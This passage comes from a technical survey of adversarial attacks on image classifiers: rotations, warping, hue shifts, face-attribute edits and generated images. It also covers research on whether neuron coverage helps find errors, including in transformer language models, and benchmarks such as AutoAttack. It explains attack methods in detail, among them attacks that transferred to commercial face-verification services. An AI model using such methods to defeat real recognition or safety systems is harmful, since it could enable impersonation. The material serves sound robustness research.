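| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradients help little in finding the rotations and shifts that fool a network. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as one random transformation, and ten random tries reduced it far more. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many local maxima where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST, they also found large flat regions. Mądry and colleagues had found no such obstacle for norm-bounded attacks. An attack with fewer parameters can therefore be harder to optimise, though searching a grid over only three parameters takes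 little computation. Random tries and grid search need only the model's outputs, so they also work without access to the weights.

Training against norm-bounded attacks gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Under grid search, an MNIST network trained this way had 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the norm-trained network had 6.0% accuracy and the ordinary one 2.8%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with norm-bounded changes, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

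Rotating an image cuts off its corners and leaves black gaps, which could cause errors by themselves. To test this, the team padded every image with a black border, so that no content was lost, and trained new networks on them. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Training a network on randomly rotated and shifted images raised its accuracy under grid search to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. A better defence trained the network on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. At test time, the network took a majority vote over several random transformations of the input. This raised accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

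### Warping

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let each pixel move separately. For every position in the new image, their attack stores a horizontal and a vertical displacement, and copies the brightness from the displaced position in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the nearest four. The brightness then varies smoothly with the displacements, so the attack can use gradients. It looks for the field of displacements f that minimises

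L_adv(x, f) + τ·L_flow(f)

L_adv is the Carlini–Wagner loss for a chosen target label. L_flow sums the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so it is zero when the whole image moves sideways and large when neighbouring pixels are pulled apart. τ, set to 0.05 in the main experiments, balances L_adv and L_flow.

The attack works only on images with some structure. Moving pixels around doesn't change the four-pixel image, because all its pixels have the same brightness. On real images, Xiao and colleagues found that the largest displacements were usually near the edges of objects.

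The warping attack produced the chosen label in at least 99.95% of attempts on three MNIST networks, and in 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Networks trained on norm-bounded attacks were more resistant, but on MNIST warping still succeeded against them 28% to 50% of the time, compared with at most 9% for FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the pixel attacks were limited to a maximum perturbation of 0.3 and warping had no limit.

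Since distance couldn't be used to show that the changes were small, Xiao and colleagues asked people to compare the images. They warped 600 ImageNet-style photographs and showed each one beside its original for two seconds, after which 93 participants picked the more realistic image. Participants chose the warped image in 47.0% of 2,740 answers, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. The margin of error was about two points, so they probably noticed a slight difference. The study didn't ask them what the images showed, although a warp this faint is unlikely to change that.

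### Hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed an image's colours without changing its shapes. They describe each pixel by hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). The attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and keeps value fixed.

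Moving the hue of an orange-brown pixel a third of the way round the colour wheel changes its red, green and blue components from 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, a green with the same saturation and value. The red component changes by 0.6, or 153/255, about 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

The attack makes up to 1,000 random tries. Each try draws a hue shift from the whole colour wheel. The saturation shift starts at zero, and its range widens with every try, because large shifts make an image grey or garish. The attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

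| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Changing only the hue fooled VGG16 on the first try for more than 14% of images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did hardly better. Training on colour-shifted images helped a great deal, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

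The targeted version succeeded on 35.4% of the images that VGG16 had classified correctly, compared with about 94% for the untargeted version. If the team tried all nine wrong labels, as their description suggests, an attacker could reach about three of them. An attacker who can adjust only two parameters has few ways to steer an image towards a particular label.

Hosseini and Poovendran assume that people still recognise an object when its colour changes. They base this on shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. They support the assumption with sample pictures but don't report a test with people. It seems safe for CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, but would fail for classes that differ mainly in colour, such as lemons and limes.

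### Attributes of a face

Adding glasses to a face or changing its age can't be done with a simple formula, unlike changing an angle or hue, so Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, made such edits with a neural network called a Fader Network. It takes a photograph and a list of attribute values, and draws the same face with those attributes. The attack feeds the edited picture to the classifier, backpropagates through both networks to find how the loss depends on each attribute value, and adjusts the values accordingly.

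The loss is an untargeted form of the Carlini–Wagner loss, which falls to zero when another class scores higher than the original one. The paper prints the two scores in the wrong order, so the loss as printed would already be zero for a correctly classified photograph.

The victim was a classifier that labels faces as male or female, tested on 500 photographs from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. The team compared their optimiser with Engstrom and colleagues' method of taking the worst of ten random settings. These are the accuracies after each attack:

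| Attributes changed | Editing network | Optimised | Worst of ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Fader | 52% | 89% |
| Age | Fader | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | Fader | 14% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader | 1% | 81% |
| Five, including moustache and hair colour | AttGAN | 70% | 33% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39% | 40% |

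With the Fader Networks, gradient search works well, and the attack gets stronger as attributes are added. With AttGAN, another face-editing network, ten random tries did much better than the optimiser with five attributes and about as well with six. The optimiser presumably missed existing errors, as gradient search did with rotations.

Some edits may have changed the correct label. A moustache is evidence that a face is male, so adding one could change how people would label the face. The attacks with the highest success rates didn't add moustaches, but a noticeably different nose or a much younger face might also change people's labels. Joshi and colleagues also show that the classifier still labelled some edited faces correctly despite severe artefacts.

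They report that their attack is stronger than FGSM and PGD, which left 91.6% and 26.2% accuracy. This comparison is weak evidence. They gave the pixel attacks an ε of 1.74, to match the largest change their own attack made, on images whose values run from −1 to 1. Every pixel could therefore move by 87% of the full range, enough to turn a portrait into almost any other image. PGD must have been badly tuned to fail on a quarter of the images with that budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack had the same budget and left no image correctly classified.

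### SemanticAdv: mixing two versions of a face

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacked face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding and accepts the pair if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold. At a threshold of 1.24, it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and at a stricter threshold of 0.60, one in 10,000. The attack is targeted because the attacker wants a photograph of one person to match a specific other person.

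Qiu and colleagues used StarGAN, an image editor with two halves. An encoder turns a photograph and a list of attributes into a feature map, a three-dimensional block of numbers, and a decoder turns the feature map into a picture. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose one attribute to change, such as hair colour.
2. Run the encoder twice on the same photograph, once with its real attributes and once with the changed one. This gives two feature maps of the same shape.
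3. Create a block of weights β, also of that shape, with every weight between 0 and 1.
4. Mix the two maps entry by entry: new entry = β × original entry + (1 − β) × edited entry.
5. Decode the mixture into a picture.
6. Compute the loss, which is the distance between the picture's embedding and the target person's, plus a penalty if neighbouring weights differ.
7. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and repeat from step 4. The distance term stops falling once it is below the threshold.

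Suppose a feature map has two entries, with values (2, 5) for the original image and (4, 1) for the edited version. Mixing the maps with a single weight always gives a point on the line between them, such as (3, 3) for a weight of 0.5. Giving each entry its own weight allows points off that line. For example, weights of 1 and 0 on the original's entries give (2, 1). With thousands of entries, separate weights allow far more mixtures than a gradual change of hair colour would.

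The attack rarely works without this freedom. Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler method with one parameter, which slides the attribute itself from its old value to its new one. They tested both methods on photographs of 1,280 people and counted an attack on a person as a success if any of 17 attribute edits worked. At the looser threshold, the simpler method succeeded for one person (0.08%), while mixing feature maps succeeded for 99.4% to 100%, depending on which layer of StarGAN they mixed. At the stricter threshold, mixing at the best layer still succeeded for 99.5%.

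The result makes it hard to tell what fooled the network. If new hair colour were enough, the one-parameter method should have worked more than once. In a further experiment on street scenes, Qiu and colleagues inserted a car, and the attacked network no longer detected a pedestrian beside it. The feature map there had 16 × 16 × 1,024 entries, or 262,144, compared with 196,608 values in the 256-by-256 colour image. If every entry had its own weight, as in the face attack, the search had more parameters than a pixel attack would. The edited attribute guides where the change appears and what it looks like, but the attack probably also uses fine detail that doesn't correspond to any named attribute.

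People noticed the changes more than they had noticed the warps. In the most demanding setting, a threshold of 0.30, 77 participants gave 2,620 answers and picked the SemanticAdv image as reasonable-looking in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Qiu and colleagues call 39.1% close to the 50% expected from guessing, which is generous given the gap of almost 11 percentage points.

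The images also transferred. Qiu and colleagues made them on their own network and submitted them to two commercial verification services without querying either beforehand:

| Attack | Face++ | AliYun |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| StarGAN edit, then Carlini–Wagner | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 53.9% | 29.5% |
| SemanticAdv | 67.7% | 36.5% |

These rates are for the looser threshold. SemanticAdv also had the highest rates at the stricter one, 48.2% on Face++ and 19.5% on AliYun. MI-FGSM had a limit on pixel distance and SemanticAdv did not, so part of the difference may come from the size of the change. The second row is the more informative comparison because it shows that editing an attribute and then adding pixel noise works less well than searching within the edit.

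A network trained on norm-bounded attacks correctly classified 46.7% of PGD images but only 10% of SemanticAdv images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2020), by Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, takes a related approach. Qiu and colleagues distinguish it from their own SemanticAdv because it alters only colour and texture.

### Images with no original

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) generated adversarial images from scratch instead of altering an existing photograph. They used a class-conditional generator G, a network that produces an image of a requested class y from a list of random numbers z. If the generator were perfect, every G(z, y) would be a legitimate image of class y, and any that the attacked network labelled differently would be an adversarial example.

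*AT-GAN* (2019) writes out their search. It starts from random numbers z⁰ and minimises

λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log C(y | G(z, y)) − max_{k≠y} log f(k | G(z, y))

The first term penalises any random number in z that moves more than ε from its starting value. This ε applies to z rather than to pixels, and a small change in z can change the whole image. The second term pushes a separate classifier C to assign high probability to class y, and the third pushes the victim f to assign high probability to some other class. In a second version, Song and colleagues also add a little trainable noise to the finished image.

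In practice, generators make mistakes, and an unnatural image might also fool classifier C, which is itself a neural network. A badly drawn 3 that looks like a 5 would count as a success if C still classified it as a 3. *AT-GAN* makes this objection and concludes that the method needs people to check its output. Joshi and colleagues mention that Song's team used online workers to judge whether the images looked natural and to confirm their class.

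The attack may also be easy to defend against. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial training soon stops it. The generator never changes, so a classifier only has to learn the images that this one generator can produce. The paper proposes a competing attack that trains the generator against the classifier under attack, and reports that the same defence fails against this new method.

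### A contest judged by people

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in telling birds from bicycles, with no distance limit and no starting image. A defender's model answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for each image. An attacker may submit any image that people judge to be unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. Every few weeks, the organisers would present a set of promising defences and offer a small prize to the first team that broke one.

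One confident error is enough to break a defence. This standard is much stricter than attack success rate, under which a model that fails on one image in a thousand looks nearly perfect. Letting a model abstain when an image is unlike anything it has seen makes the task fairer. Using two very different classes, birds and bicycles, also avoids the changed labels that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, and an image halfway between the two isn't a valid entry.

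Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be able to avoid all confident errors only on unambiguous tasks like this one. Judging the contest is also less convenient than checking a norm bound, because somebody has to look at every image that an attacker claims as a success.

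## 2019 to 2026: whether higher neuron coverage finds more errors

DeepXplore found fewer disagreements between networks when its coverage term was on than when it was off. Its designers accepted this in exchange for more varied errors. In 2019, other researchers began to test whether coverage helps find errors at all.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues argued that the errors credited to coverage more likely come from the accompanying adversarial search. They found adversarial examples throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. If the search is responsible, a coverage-guided tool would find many errors even if steering it towards uncovered regions didn't help.

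### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, cite this finding as a possible reason for their results. (They are a different team from the one that developed MI-FGSM.) They trained 25 classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then retrained each classifier separately on the examples from each attack, producing 75 more classifiers.

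For every network, they measured the neuron coverage of the standard test set and compared it with two estimates of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how far an image can change before any adversarial example appears. The global Lipschitz constant, calculated from the weights, limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. A higher CLEVER score or a lower Lipschitz constant suggests a more robust network.

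They compared the measures using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, tau was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Among DeepGauge's criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and the correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

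This comparison shows that a network isn't more robust just because ordinary images activate more of its neurons. Someone testing a single network needs to know whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more of its errors. The comparison gives little evidence about that, because the team kept the test images fixed and varied the network.

In a second comparison, closer to practice, the team tested whether retraining improved robustness more when the adversarial examples had added more coverage. They found no such link, and the only significant correlation, for top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, was negative.

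### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tried to raise coverage directly. They added a term to untargeted versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD. In the Carlini–Wagner version, the search minimises

α·L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ·Σₗ div(outₗ(x + δ), U), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

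The first two terms make up the ordinary attack. L is a loss that falls as the network h moves away from the correct label y, and α sets its weight relative to the size of the change δ. In the third term, outₗ is the list of neuron outputs in layer l, and U is a uniform distribution, in which every neuron responds equally. div is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the outputs are equal and grows as a few neurons dominate. A larger λ makes the attack favour inputs that spread activity across each layer more strongly.

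The term is only a stand-in for coverage, as a layer of four neurons shows. Treat each output as a share of the layer's total, and count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds 0.2 after the layer's outputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Outputs | Divergence | Rescaled outputs | Neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1, 0.125, 0.125, 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.36 | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 3 of 4 |
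| 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.05 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 |

The second row has lower divergence and higher coverage than the first. The third row is the most even, but the rescaling turns its three equal outputs into zeros. In the experiments, the term usually worked as intended and raised coverage at a threshold of 0.2 by an average of 17% of its original value. On one driving network, however, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

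Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the attacks on four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two driving networks. For the driving networks, they sorted steering angles into 2-degree intervals and treated these as labels. Each test suite had 100 images, and they made 2,095 suites by varying the attack's settings, λ and the layer that the new term acted on. The average success rate fell as λ rose:

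| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

An attack's success rate is likely to fall somewhat whenever the attack must also optimize for a second goal. Adding a term that rewarded blue pixels, for example, would probably lower it too. The table shows that a single search finds fewer errors when it also tries to increase coverage, but it can't show whether inputs with high coverage are worse at revealing errors.

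The starting success rate of 65% is also surprisingly low for untargeted white-box attacks on undefended networks, especially with PGD budgets of 0.1 to 0.3. The attacks may have been badly tuned. The success rate is one minus the accuracy after the attack, so it also counts any images the network already got wrong.

Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds gave 64 combinations in which to correlate measured coverage with attack success. The correlation was strongly positive (at least 0.7) in only two, both for the same digit classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack. It was negative in 33 and could not be calculated in eight.

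Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Their correlations support a milder claim, that coverage doesn't predict how many errors a suite finds. Most of the correlations were weak, and for thresholds above zero their averages lay between −0.08 and 0.09. Networks differed widely. With PGD and a threshold of 0.5, the correlation was 0.53 for a ResNet and −0.52 for a small digit classifier. The researchers caution that the lack of correlation they found is not evidence about causation, and that they don't claim neuron coverage is useless.

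### Why so many digits became 8

Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that raising neuron coverage can make a search find the same kind of error repeatedly, which Pei and colleagues had hoped it would prevent. They took 30 images of each digit that a small convolutional network classified correctly and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 0.34, and 45% of the network's predictions became "8".

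This happened because some digits activate more neurons than others before any attack. The team measured the coverage of 100 images of each digit at ten thresholds and ranked the digits at each one. The 8 had the highest coverage overall, with an average rank of 2.1, and the 6 had the lowest, with 8.6. An easy way to activate more neurons is to make the network mistake an image for a digit that already activates many, and the untargeted success criterion allowed this. Digits with low coverage, such as 1, 6 and 9, were among the rarest predictions.

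The team measured the balance of the predictions with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a population is divided among species. It is 1 if all ten labels are equally common and 0 if only one appears. They report a score of 0.26, which must be a mistake. With 45% of predictions at "8", the lowest possible score is 0.30, which occurs when all the other predictions share a single label.

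The skew towards 8 is not typical. Across all 64 settings, only 21 correlations between coverage and evenness were negative, though only three were strong and positive. The average correlation was slightly positive at every threshold for both attacks. One possible reason is that a large λ makes the attack fail more often, so more images keep their original labels, which were balanced.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether maximum coverage is a sensible goal. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image containing both covers both neurons, so adding images of a vehicle alone, a sign alone or an empty road would not increase coverage. A network with n such neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of activity, and the simplest way to maximise coverage is to aim for the one in which every neuron is active. Visualisations also show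 that some real neurons, unlike those in this example, respond to unrelated things such as cats, foxes and cars.

### Whether the images still look natural

An error on an unrecognisable image is of little use to a tester. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness automatically with two scores that rely on an ImageNet network. The Inception Score is high when the network is confident about each image and the whole set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the network's features for the altered and original images, and is low when those features are similar. The team left out the digit classifiers because both scores were designed for natural images.

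Of 64 correlations, 44 linked higher coverage to less natural images, and one linked it strongly to more natural ones. In one pair of test suites, the suite with coverage of 0.29 had an FID of 0.10, while the suite with coverage of 0.33 had an FID of 2.96 and looked noisier. More than half of the PGD results were not statistically significant. The team attributes this to PGD's norm bound, which lets naturalness vary only slightly.

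They also ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the driving scenes these tools produced were completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could choose a steering angle from such an image, so a "wrong" prediction on it isn't evidence of a fault. Coverage had no strong positive correlation with error detection, naturalness or balance in the DeepXplore suites, and in the DeepTest suites it had one only with balance.

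### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

Coverage could still be useful if inputs that raise it made better training data. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested this on eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They generated many adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most, and added them to the training set. They did this ten times and trained a network on each successive set.

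Coverage rose with each addition, but robustness didn't rise steadily. The team compared the coverage criteria with eleven measures of how well an attack worked, including its success rate, the size of its changes and how well its examples survived blurring. All the correlations they plot lie between −0.4 and 0.4. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, the original training images already covered every neuron, so simple neuron coverage could not increase.

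Yan and colleagues also compared PGD with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that changes an image's brightness, contrast, blur, noise, position and angle. DeepHunter discards an image if any pixel changes by more than a set limit, but this limit is looser than is usual for gradient attacks. Coverage-guided methods could find adversarial examples, but their changes were usually larger and easier to see. Yan and colleagues compare using such images to testing a program with inputs it was never meant to accept.

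Networks retrained on examples from a coverage-guided method resisted that method but not PGD, while networks trained against PGD resisted PGD but not the coverage-guided methods. Yan and colleagues attributed this to the different kinds of change the methods make, since DeepHunter can also rotate and blur images. Their explanation fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that training against norm-bounded attacks gives little protection from rotations.

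Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and a fourth dataset, and largely confirmed its findings. They then tested the explanation by limiting DeepHunter to differentiable changes, such as small adjustments to pixel values. Training against gradient attacks still didn't repair the errors it found, so rotation and blurring can't be the whole reason. The size of the changes may also contribute, because training within a small norm bound does little to make a network resist larger changes.

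This result gives testers a reason to keep using tools such as DeepHunter, which find errors that remain after PGD training. It doesn't show that coverage guidance helps find those errors, since the same image changes might expose them without it.

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues divided DeepHunter's examples into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each kind. A statistical test found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting networks, so any advantage from raising coverage was too small for the test to detect.

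### A criterion based on covariance

Some researchers tried to improve the measure. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed a criterion called NLC that needs no threshold and looks at neurons together. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, describe it as a sum of covariances. For one layer, it is

Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|, where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) = E[(nᵢ − E[nᵢ])(nⱼ − E[nⱼ])]

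Here nᵢ is the output of neuron i, and E is the average over the test suite. When i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is its variance, which measures how much its output varies. For two different neurons, it measures how much their outputs rise and fall together. The total for a network is the sum of the values for its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each of three test suites has four inputs:

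| Suite | Outputs of the two neurons | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 2) | 4 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and no rescaling, ordinary neuron coverage is 100% for all three suites. NLC detects that the first suite never changes the neurons' outputs. But it counts outputs that change together as extra coverage, so it ranks the third suite above the second, even though the second produces every combination of low and high outputs.

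Unlike neuron coverage, NLC can also fall when a tester adds an input. If a neuron's outputs so far are 0 and 4, their variance is 4, and an input that gives an output of 2 lowers it to 2.67. A variant called NLC+ avoids this by ignoring inputs that don't increase the covariances, but its value then depends on the order of the inputs. Outputs of 0, 4 and 2, in that order, give a value of 4 because NLC+ ignores the last input, while 2, 0 and 4 give 2.67 because it keeps all three.

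### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this research used image networks. Ren and colleagues, who include DeepGauge's first author, tested coverage criteria on transformers, the design behind current language models. Their models ranged from BERT, with 110 million weights, to a version of Llama with 7 billion. They counted each output of the attention and feed-forward modules as a neuron and averaged its value over all the words and word fragments in a text.

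Their first experiment avoids a weakness in DeepGauge's experiment, where adding adversarial images also doubled the size of the test suite. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, and added either 5,000 adversarial versions, whose small edits changed the model's answer, or 5,000 noisy versions, whose similar edits did not. For example, in one question about medicine, misspelling "medicine" changed the answer, but misspelling "How" did not.

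Adding adversarial texts raised coverage noticeably, but adding noisy ones raised it almost as much. These are the changes for the models that, like Llama, generate text one word or fragment at a time, in percentage points for the first four criteria and in hundredths for NLC and NLC+:

| Criterion | Change from noisy texts | Change from adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | +1.9 | +4.1 |
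| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | +3.8 | +4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | +21.6 | +22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | +21.8 | +22.6 |
| NLC | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| NLC+ | +2.5 | +1.8 |

Ren and colleagues report 0.32% extra coverage from adversarial texts across all models and criteria. Their results section also gives 0.28%, and the changes they list for each type of model average 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are very small. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, but none of those for NLC or NLC+ were. Coverage thus depends mainly on whether the text is new, and hardly at all on whether the model gets it wrong.

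The criteria were better at recognising variety. The team compared the 5,000 original texts with suites of slightly altered copies of a small sample, one the same size as the original suite and one larger. A useful criterion should give the original suite the highest coverage and the smaller suite of copies the lowest. For Llama, neuron boundary coverage was 45.0% on the original suite, 36.2% on the larger suite of copies and 26.3% on the smaller one. The expected order held in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation.

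The exceptions included NLC and low thresholds, at which the original texts already covered almost every neuron. The team reported that the two versions of NLC gave the expected order in only 4 of 10 cases, but it counted one of those four by mistake, since the values 0.479, 0.481 and 0.442 are not in that order.

Most criteria also gave higher coverage to suites that contained more than one class. In 30 of 33 cases, coverage rose as expected from 2,500 texts of one class to 5,000 of that class, and again to 5,000 divided between two classes. The second increase is more informative than the first, because a larger suite usually covers more and only the second comparison keeps the size the same. These results suggest that coverage could help someone choose a varied set of texts to label, even if it doesn't help them find errors.

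The last experiment asked whether coverage can guide a search for errors. Starting from 1,000 texts, the team generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided versions, a text that raised coverage went back into the queue for further changes. The number of adversarial texts among the 10,000 was:

| Guidance | Adversarial texts |
|---|---|
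| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract's gain of 4.56% is the difference in percentage points between the first row (15.89%) and the last (20.45%). The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches nothing in these results. Neuron coverage alone added 15 adversarial texts, few enough that the increase could be due to chance.

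Ren and colleagues say that combining the criteria produces a larger gain because they capture different aspects of the model. This is doubtful, because boundary coverage already includes every neuron that strong neuron activation coverage counts. The combined search keeps a text if any criterion rises, so strong neuron activation coverage can't have made it keep any text that the other two criteria would have missed.

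Repeated editing may explain part of the gain. A text that goes back into the queue can accumulate several edits, which makes an error more likely and may also change the correct answer. A fairer baseline would return randomly chosen texts to the queue just as often. Without that baseline, the experiment can't rule out the objection Li and colleagues raised in 2019, that errors attributed to coverage are due to the search itself.

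## 2020 to 2026: standard tests of norm-bounded and transfer attacks

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, as defensive distillation had shown. Designers who test a defence with a badly tuned attack will unintentionally report too high an accuracy. From 2020, researchers increasingly ran the same set of attacks on every defence. Others later compared transfer attacks on a common set of images and victim networks.

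### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It leaves the user no settings to tune, and runs four attacks in turn within a fixed budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the four:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-Projected Gradient Descent is a form of PGD that sets its own step size. When progress stalls, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far.
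- **APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss.** The search is the same, but the loss uses the scores instead of the probabilities.
- **Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB).** This is a minimum-distance attack that looks for a nearby class boundary, as DeepFool does.
- **Square.** This attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the network's scores but no gradient.

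An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Suppose a network gets ten images right, one attack fools images 1 to 6, and another fools images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 40% under the first attack and 50% under the second, but only 20% when an image must withstand both.

The DLR loss deals with the rounding problem that Carlini and Wagner found. In its untargeted form it is

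DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct label's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. Square covers a different weakness: a misleading gradient can't stop an attack that doesn't use one.

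AutoAttack's goal is untargeted, but its standard version aims the DLR and FAB attacks at nine wrong labels in turn. Suppose label B is the runner-up for some image, but reaching it takes a perturbation slightly over the budget, while reaching label C takes one slightly under. An untargeted search may head for B and get stuck. A run aimed at C can succeed, and ending at any other wrong label also counts, since the target only gives the search a direction. Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this with PGD on MNIST.

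AutoAttack uses most of its computation on images it never fools. Scionis and colleagues counted its queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. It averaged 195 queries per image on a network where it fooled every image, and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1% accuracy. These figures imply about 9,800 queries for each image that survives all four attacks.

### From one budget to a whole curve

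RobustBench publicly ranks robust models by their accuracy against AutoAttack at one perturbation budget per norm. Scionis and colleagues object that the ranking could change at another budget, and that nobody can tell how much further a stronger attack would have lowered accuracy.

Some evaluations replace fixed-budget attacks with minimum-distance attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. These distances give the network's accuracy at every budget. For example, suppose a network misclassifies one of five images with no attack, and the smallest changes that fool it on the other four are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Its accuracy is 80% with no attack, 40% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at 1.0.

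An attack may miss the smallest change, so they run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. Take four images that the network first classifies correctly:

| Image | Attack A's distance | Attack B's distance | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With the smaller distances, accuracy reaches zero at a budget of 3, and the area under the accuracy curve up to that point is 2. With no attack, the area would be 3, so the best available result removes 1. Attack A leaves an area of 2.25. It therefore removes 0.75, and its "optimality" is 75%. Attack B also has 75%, but together they have 100% because each does well on images where the other does badly.

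The team then decided how to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that gives the largest gain in average optimality per query. It can start an attack, run it for longer, restart it from a random point, or aim it at one of the nine wrong labels the network is most confident in. They chose the mixture on 17 defences and tested it on 13 others.

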